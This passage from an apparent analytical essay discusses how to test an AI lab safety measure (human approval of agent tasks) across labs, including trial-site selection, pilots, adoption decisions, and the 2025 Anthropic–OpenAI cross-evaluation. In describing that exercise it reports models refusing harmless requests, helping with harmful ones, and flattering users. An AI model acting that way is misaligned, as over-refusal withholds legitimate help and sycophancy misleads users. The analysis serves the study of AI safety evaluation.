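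If the trial lab was keen on the measure, the next trial should be at a lab that is not. A regulator could choose that lab instead of asking for volunteers, and let outsiders count the incidents. A large difference between the two results would suggest that tau is large, while a similar result would be some evidence that approval does not depend on enthusiasm.

Several labs could also adopt the measure at different times, in an order chosen at random. This is most useful for measures that apply to a whole company, such as a new rule for releasing models. For approval, each lab can instead assign its own tasks at random, as the first lab did.

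Formal methods can help with choosing trial sites. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the largest amount by which the effect could differ between each pair of sites. Each site without a trial relies on the result from the most similar site that has one. The method chooses trial sites to minimise the sum of these possible differences.

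For example, suppose an analyst places five labs on a line according to how stretched their engineers are, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 2, D at 6 and E at 7. The measure's effects at any two labs can differ by at most the distance between them. If only A has run a trial, the distances from A to the other four labs add up to 16. If each lab is measured from its nearest trial, a second trial at B would reduce the total to 12, and one at D or E would reduce it to 4. B is probably the easiest lab to recruit, because it is most like A, but a trial there would add little.

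Gechter and colleagues use a similar principle but start from a prior about the effect at each site, which a pilot can improve. In their application, the best sites were fairly typical, and experiments were most valuable where it was uncertain whether the programme would work. Bouyamourn's method lets researchers guard against error in a particular direction. This suits AI labs, where the main worry is that later adopters will be less willing than the first. He applied the method to an experiment with small classes in Tennessee, assuming that the experiment had included too few poor schools, and found that it produced less bias than existing methods.

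All three methods require information about the sites before the trial. With only a handful of labs, much of that information will be judgement, but an analyst can compare every possible choice of labs.

A small pilot at a new lab reduces uncertainty about that lab much more than a second trial elsewhere does. In the worked example, the top of the range for a new lab is about 13 times the bottom. If tau stays at 0.6, a second trial as precise as the first, at a lab with no selection bias, reduces that ratio to about 11. A pilot at the new lab with a standard error of 0.5 reduces it to 4, and about 120 tasks in each group would be enough for such a pilot.

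### When two labs tested each other's models

Labs can compare their results only if they measure outcomes in comparable ways. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own results the same day.

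Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and two of its own. An AI agent based on Claude played users and made up situations over long conversations, then another copy of Claude graded the tested model's behaviour. OpenAI's o3 often matched or outperformed Anthropic's best public models, but refused more harmless requests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

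Anthropic had a commercial reason to make its own models look good, so its praise for o3 is more credible than the same praise from OpenAI would be. Its tests could still favour Claude by accident. The grader was usually not told which model it was grading, but it was a Claude model.

Bowman and colleagues did not aim for precise comparisons. They knew their own models better, had no access to the other models' private reasoning, and tested versions without some of the filters that protect ordinary users. They also warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on the situations the testers chose. The scores therefore could not be used as the 10% and 2% in the calculation above.

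The exercise compared finished models and did not test a safety measure. To test one, each company could run the same tests on the other's model before and after a change in training. This would not work for the approval rule, because a rival using the model's public interface cannot see what engineers do inside the company. Outsiders with access to internal records would have to measure that.

OpenAI and Anthropic considered repeating the exercise in September 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the proposed agreement would be legally binding but cover only commercially available models, and that neither company would keep the other's data. They had not yet completed an agreement.

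Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the plan as having no government oversight. The body could set one definition of an incident for every lab, but it would be comparing the results of the companies that founded it.

### When one trial is enough

Better evidence takes time to gather, and incidents continue in the meantime. Montiel Olea and colleagues treat further testing as a third option besides adopting or rejecting a programme. A lab can also adopt the measure now and test it while it is in use.

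Suppose the new lab runs 1,000 agent tasks a month and has 100 incidents. The middle estimate of the risk ratio was 0.46. The average over all the possibilities is higher, at 0.63, because incidents could double or triple but can't fall by more than 100%. The lab should therefore expect approval to prevent about 37 incidents a month. If approval costs $20 a task, or $20,000 a month, it is worth adopting when the average incident does more than about $550 of damage.

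Waiting a year for a second trial would mean about 440 more incidents on average. The lab can do better still if it adopts approval now, keeps a small comparison group without it, and drops the measure after two months if incidents have risen. The table gives the expected change in incidents over the first year if two months are enough to tell whether approval helps. It doesn't include the small loss from leaving the comparison group without approval.

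| | tau = 0.6 | tau = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a year | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt and keep whatever happens | −440 | +290 |
| Adopt and drop after two months if it does harm | −545 | −340 |

If labs differ greatly, permanent adoption makes things worse on average, even though approval would probably help, because the few labs where incidents multiply outweigh the many where they fall. The exact figure of 290 depends on rare, extreme results that the model may exaggerate. But if labs can stop early, they limit the damage where incidents multiply and keep the benefit where they fall, so adoption is worthwhile at either value of tau.

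One trial is therefore enough if a measure is cheap and easy to reverse, and any harm would show up quickly. More evidence is needed when failure would be catastrophic or too rare to notice within a few months. A legal mandate is also harder to reverse than a company rule, though lawmakers could give it an expiry date.

Even a cheap measure becomes dangerous if a lab takes more risks because of it. Suppose the lab trusts the published 80% reduction and lets its agents do twice as many tasks. It would expect incidents to fall from 100 a month to 40, but with the average risk ratio of 0.63, they would rise to about 127. A lab that adopts approval on the strength of one trial should keep its other safeguards, and should not give its agents more freedom until it has results from its own trial.
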